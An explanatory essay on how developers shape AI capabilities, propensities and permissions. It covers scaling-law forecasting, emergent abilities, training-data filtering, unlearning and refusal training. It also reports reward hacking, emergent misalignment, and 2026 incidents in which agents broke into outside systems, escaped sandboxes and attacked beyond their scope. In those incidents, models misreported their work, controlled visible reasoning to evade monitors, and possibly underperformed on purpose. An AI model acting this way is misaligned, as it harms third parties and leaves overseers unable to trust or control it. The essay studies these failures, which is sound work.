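Developers influence what a model learns by choosing what to train it on. They may want to set the model's capabilities, propensities and permissions. Capabilities are what it can do when someone uses it well. Propensities are what it tends to do. Permissions are what the people running it allow it to do, such as opening web pages, running programs or spending money.

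Suppose a company gives an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps) the job of tidying its customer records. The agent won't delete the records if it can't work out how to, has no tendency to, or lacks the password it would need. Any one of these is enough, but the company has to be right about which one it is relying on.

The claim that a program can do only what its designers' code allows is most plausible when it is about what a model is permitted to do, because ordinary software can block a request for a file. The claim is much weaker when it is about what a model is able to do or tends to do, because these depend on the learned weights.

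### Why loss is easier to forecast than skill

Training a large model is expensive, so developers want to know in advance how good it will be. They train a series of small models, measure the losses and fit a curve called a scaling law. One common form is

loss = c + a / Cᵇ

Here C is the amount of computing used in training, and a, b and c are numbers chosen to fit the results. The loss can never fall below c, however much computing the developer uses. Suppose c is 1.7, and a developer trains three small models, each with ten times as much computing as the last, that have losses of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.34. The part above 1.7 has shrunk by a fifth each time, from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64, so the next model should have a loss of about 2.21.

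According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve like this to results from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

A developer can conclude much less about particular skills from such a forecast. The loss is an average over many tokens, so surprises on individual subjects tend to cancel out. A fall from 2.34 to 2.21 could come from better grammar, better chemistry or both. A skill that matters as rarely as factoring does in Yudkowsky's example barely affects the average.

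Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe another difficulty in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* To forecast a model's score on many multiple-choice tests, a developer must forecast how likely particular mistakes will become, as well as how likely the correct answers will become. This is because a model gets a question right on these tests if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any of the wrong options listed. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and each wrong option 0.01, with the rest spread over everything else it might write. A larger model gives the correct option 0.04 but one tempting wrong option 0.05. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct option twice the probability that the small model did.

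### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, started a long dispute. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tests, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 nearly always failed at three-digit addition, while the version with 13 billion weights began to succeed. If abilities arrive like this, developers can't foresee them from tests on small models, as *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, concludes.

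Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that the suddenness might be a mirage produced by the way researchers keep score. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, measures that count an answer as simply right or wrong show sharp jumps, while the probabilities that models give to the right tokens improve smoothly. A task with ten steps shows how this can happen. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰:

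| Success rate per step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Evaluators who counted only completed tasks would see almost no successes until the success rate per step passed 0.7, and then a steep rise. They could have forecast that rise by measuring single steps, on which the same model improves steadily. But the steep rise still matters to anyone affected by the completed task. If the ten steps make up a cyberattack, raising the success rate per step from 0.8 to 0.95 takes the model from usually failing to usually succeeding.

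Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation probably covers some emergent abilities but not others. Before they published it, Wei and colleagues had rescored three tasks with measures that give credit for partly correct answers, and the jumps in performance remained.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) raises a different objection, that some of the smooth measures don't track the ability in question. One is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Suppose a test has four options per question, and the right answer is equally likely to be in any position. A model that always gives the first option a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. The second model's score is twice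 as good, even though neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Du and colleagues proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher pre-training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it, instead of defining emergence by model size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their finding that such abilities appear when the loss reaches a tipping point, even when performance is measured on a continuous scale. Scaling laws can predict when a model's loss will reach a given level, so developers could predict when an ability will appear if they knew its tipping point. But they can't locate that point until some model has passed it.

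The same review describes a third position. Lu and colleagues (2024) attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. If they are right, the abilities are less mysterious but not much easier to foresee, because a developer would still have to guess which tasks people could teach the model with examples.

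Most of this dispute is about what pre-training produces. Leading models now also get long training on rewards, which can greatly change their skills without a comparable change in how well they predict web text.

### Predicting skills and finding them late

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI also predicted how well the model would do on a set of short programming problems, using results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

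On another test, extrapolating from earlier models would have given the wrong prediction for GPT-4. The test described bets and required the model to judge whether each had been a wise decision, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse at this than smaller ones, perhaps because the outcome influenced their answers more, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

To forecast Llama 3's test scores in 2024, Meta first predicted how much probability the finished model would give to correct answers, then used earlier models to convert this into a score. The forecast for a set of school science questions was only slightly too low, although the finished model used several thousand times as much computing as the largest small model trained for the first step. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan and colleagues compared about 100 public models and found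 that a few underlying factors explained most of the differences in their test scores. They could use these factors to predict some apparently sudden abilities from weaker models.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task they could not yet do. This made the ability appear earlier, which let the researchers estimate when it would appear without the extra training. In some cases they could make predictions about models trained with four times as much computing. The method is useful for the next model in a series, but developers can only use it to test for skills they already suspect will appear.

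A single score for general ability doesn't show these differences between skills. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses two models that OpenAI released that November. The models had very close scores on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, but differed greatly on several separate tests.

People also discover abilities in models after their release. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on one set of problems from 18% to 79%. In September 2023, users found that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a text-completion model, played chess at a rating of around 1750 if they gave it the moves in the notation of published games. Nobody had changed the weights in either case. A test can therefore show that a model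 has an ability, but a poor score is much weaker evidence that it lacks one.

### Leaving dangerous subjects out of the training text

Developers may be able to prevent a particular ability even if they can't foresee every one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing a dangerous subject from the pre-training text keeps a model ignorant of it. They chose biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and measured how much the model knew with a public set of harmless questions on related topics.

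The researchers trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens, and the main difference between them was how strictly the researchers had filtered the text. The filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for technical terms that another language model had collected from papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed straight away.
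2. A small language model, which had learned from examples labelled by experts, examined the rest and separated dangerous material from ordinary biology.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every pre-training document the first stage had flagged, 8.4% of the total. Running both stages took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The original multiple-choice test was a poor measure of what a model didn't know, because always picking the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably fall.

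The filtered models were also still resistant to learning the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, people can consistently undo other safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer.

However, the filtered models had lost only certain facts, not the ability to read and reason, so they could use the missing information when the researchers included it in the input. A product that searches the web could therefore find what the filter removed, although a person with the same search tool could find it too. This can be useful to a developer who offers a model only through its own service, because the developer could connect the model to a database of sensitive material for trusted users and provide it to everyone else without that database.

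The experiment supports the claim that models are limited by their data, at least for facts that they cannot work out from other facts. It doesn't show that filtering would work as well for skills. A developer who wants a good programming assistant can't remove everything that would help someone find security flaws, because much of it is ordinary knowledge of how programs work. The models were also small, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the original questions. A model that can prove new theorems might be able to work out some of what a filter removed.

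Filtering has to happen before the most expensive stage of training, so mistakes are expensive to correct. The strict filter also removed some harmless biology text. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false information about the subject, which they had Claude write. This often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false text made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

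### Changing or restricting a finished model

Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge a model has already learned. One such method, circuit breaking, trains the model to compute different internal numbers than before for text on a forbidden subject, and the same numbers as before for other text. This disrupts the calculation that would lead to an answer. In the tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering at first, and slightly better on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Unlike filtering, it also stopped models from using dangerous facts supplied in their input.

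But circuit breaking soon failed when the researchers continued training on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. So a company could accidentally remove the protection by adapting such a model to its own documents. Other unlearning methods have damaged abilities that developers wanted to keep, and it is hard to test whether knowledge is gone or only hidden. Samyak Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, concluded that later training typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities and rarely removes them.

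Refusal training makes a model less likely to share dangerous knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge. Developers train the model on examples or preferences that favor declining dangerous requests. This lets them draw finer distinctions than a filter can. For example, the model can answer a nurse's question about a poison but refuse to help someone use it on another person. The training also sometimes makes the model refuse harmless requests, and users can get past a refusal with unusual wording, a technique called a jailbreak.

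Success with one model doesn't guarantee success with the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 lost some of that resistance and that the company had to adjust what the models would refuse.

The last method limits who can use the model and what it can do, without changing its weights. A developer can check customers' identities, scan requests and replies, or run an agent on a computer with no internet connection. The developer can change these limits in an afternoon, whereas removing a subject from pre-training can take months. But the limits also deny useful functions to many legitimate users, such as people who defend computer networks. They work only while the developer controls the weights, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues estimate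 that open models are only six to twelve months behind closed ones.

| Method | What it changes | Main cost | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training text | Capability that depends on particular facts | Loss of some harmless text, and no cheap way to correct mistakes | Supplying the facts in the input |
| Unlearning | Capability, often only on the surface | Damage to other abilities | Further training |
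| Refusal training | Propensity | Refusing harmless requests | Unusual requests or further training |
| Limits on access and tools | Permission | Less useful to legitimate users | Setup mistakes or release of the weights |

O'Brien and colleagues got the best results by combining filtering with circuit breaking, but no combination they tested withstood every attempt to undo it.

### Training that changes more than intended

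Each of these methods aims at one subject or one kind of request, but training can also affect behavior well beyond its target. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues took models already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained them further on examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention the flaws. After GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 such examples, about 20% of its replies to a set of selected questions unrelated to programming were hostile or harmful. The original model almost never gave such replies.

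Betley and colleagues did not get this result with secure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that they also did not get it when the user in the examples had requested flawed code for teaching purposes, so the flawed code can't be the whole cause. A likely explanation is that the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people unsafe code. In human writing, people who do one harmful thing tend to do others, so a model trained on it may associate one kind of harm with others. The training text thus had an influence that nobody had written into the examples.

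Rewards can also produce unintended behaviour. In reward exploitation, or reward hacking, a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The program learned by trial and error, without any human text, and was rewarded for points instead of for finishing the race. Its boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it crashed into other boats and caught fire, it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

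Language models trained with rewards do similar things. In June 2025 METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. When METR asked the model whether its behavior matched the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times. So o3 could recognize what the user wanted, but its training had not made it reliably act on that. More capable models may exploit rewards more often because they find more weaknesses in the scoring.

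Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic connected the two effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating could earn the reward. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other ways. For example, when it worked on software for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken that software in 12% of the tests. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but misbehaved much less in other ways. As with the insecure code, what the model learned depended on how its training presented the act, so designers who understand such an effect can sometimes reduce it with a few sentences of instructions.

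### Agents outside their assigned scope in 2026

The systems involved in the incidents of 2026 had learned from rewards as well as text, and they could act through tools. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, which makes the attack similar to reward exploitation.

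Anthropic had similar problems. That month, it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The test environments were misconfigured and did not confine the models as intended.

Other incidents happened during ordinary work. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes OpenAI agents collecting information from US government websites. At the Department of Education, they found developer keys for access to government data, although they gathered only public information. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, agents posted freely available information elsewhere on the internet without being told to. Transluce, another AI evaluator, reported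 that what appeared to be OpenAI agents had also tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found flaws unknown to OpenAI, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

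This is all consistent with the claim that a program can do only what its code allows. The research model reached the internet because the software around it permitted the connection. That limit did not protect the designers because the code allowed more than they realized.

### GPT-6 Astra and its withheld successor

OpenAI grades its models' dangerous abilities, and Critical is the highest grade. In July 2026 it rated the GPT-5.6 models one level lower in cybersecurity because they could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended systems by themselves. In August it said only that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, which received that rating when it was released on 3 September. OpenAI said that Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.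 The company established the rating by testing the trained model, not by forecasting what training would produce.

OpenAI left this capability in the weights and restricted its use. It made Astra more cautious with users its systems had flagged as risky, and added monitoring for unauthorized actions whenever outside customers used Astra with tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. OpenAI kept this approach with GPT-6.2 and planned to relax the refusals only for a separately approved group.

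Evidence is mixed on how readily Astra exceeds its instructions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated security work by the UK government's AI Security Institute, however, Astra completed an attack on a third party outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The tests did not touch any real systems, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were switched off, according to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

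The institute's figures count completed attacks, so they combine a model's capability with its propensity to attack. If both models had attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and Sol had succeeded in a sixth of its attempts while Astra succeeded in three-quarters, the results would have been about 7% and 30%. Astra could therefore be about as inclined to attack as Sol, but more dangerous because it is better at the task. Propensity still played a part, since Astra's reasoning often included the limits of its task, which it then exceeded. The attacks became much rarer when the researchers told it that anything not listed was out of scope, but a user has to think of giving that instruction.

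OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but decided against it in late September. According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), the company had designed the model to work more independently and to persist when it met an obstacle. In tests, it sometimes tried to use tools or services without proper authorization, and it was more likely to mislead users about what it had done. The persistence OpenAI wanted seems to have caused part of the problem. OpenAI can still use the underlying model as a starting point for further training.

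OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after what Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as an effort to establish stronger safeguards. According to the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, the new version did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had cited the way GPT-6.1 reported on its work as one reason for holding that model back, so at least part of this weakness may have survived.

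### Failed control or working safeguards

One reading of these events is that OpenAI lost control of its systems. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. Its research model got onto the internet two months later, after the company had paused training once and strengthened its controls. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

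The other reading is that the safeguards worked. OpenAI's tests revealed the problems with GPT-6.1 before the public could use it, and the company gave up a planned release while it was competing for customers and raising money. When its research model escaped, OpenAI stopped training, disclosed the incident and looked for further weaknesses. Condon reports that the incidents on government sites did not appear to expose any nonpublic information.

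Each reading fits some of the events better than others. OpenAI did not manage to prevent an unwanted propensity in GPT-6.1 during training, but it detected the propensity and withheld the model. In the Hugging Face attack, permissions failed and outsiders noticed first. Withholding a release protects the public but does not contain the model during training and testing, when both the Hugging Face attack and the September escape occurred.

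The second reading also depends on tests continuing to reveal how models behave when nobody is testing them. Financial Express reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed instructions to alter its visible reasoning in 60.9% of cases when that reasoning was roughly 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers read this reasoning to check for bad intentions, so a model that can control it is harder to monitor. OpenAI has seen Astra evade its monitors mostly when researchers told it to try, but Astra was better at this in some tests and showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested.

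Capability tests can underestimate a model, because it might do badly on purpose. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 did this in biology, where OpenAI's tests showed little progress but one outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He may be wrong, since other evaluators had mixed results and different tests can give different results for ordinary reasons.

Blocking internet access is cruder than any of these tests, but developers can do it without knowing what a model would do with a connection. It suits training better than deployment, because customers want agents that can work on the web for them. For those agents, developers have to decide which sites, accounts and actions to allow.
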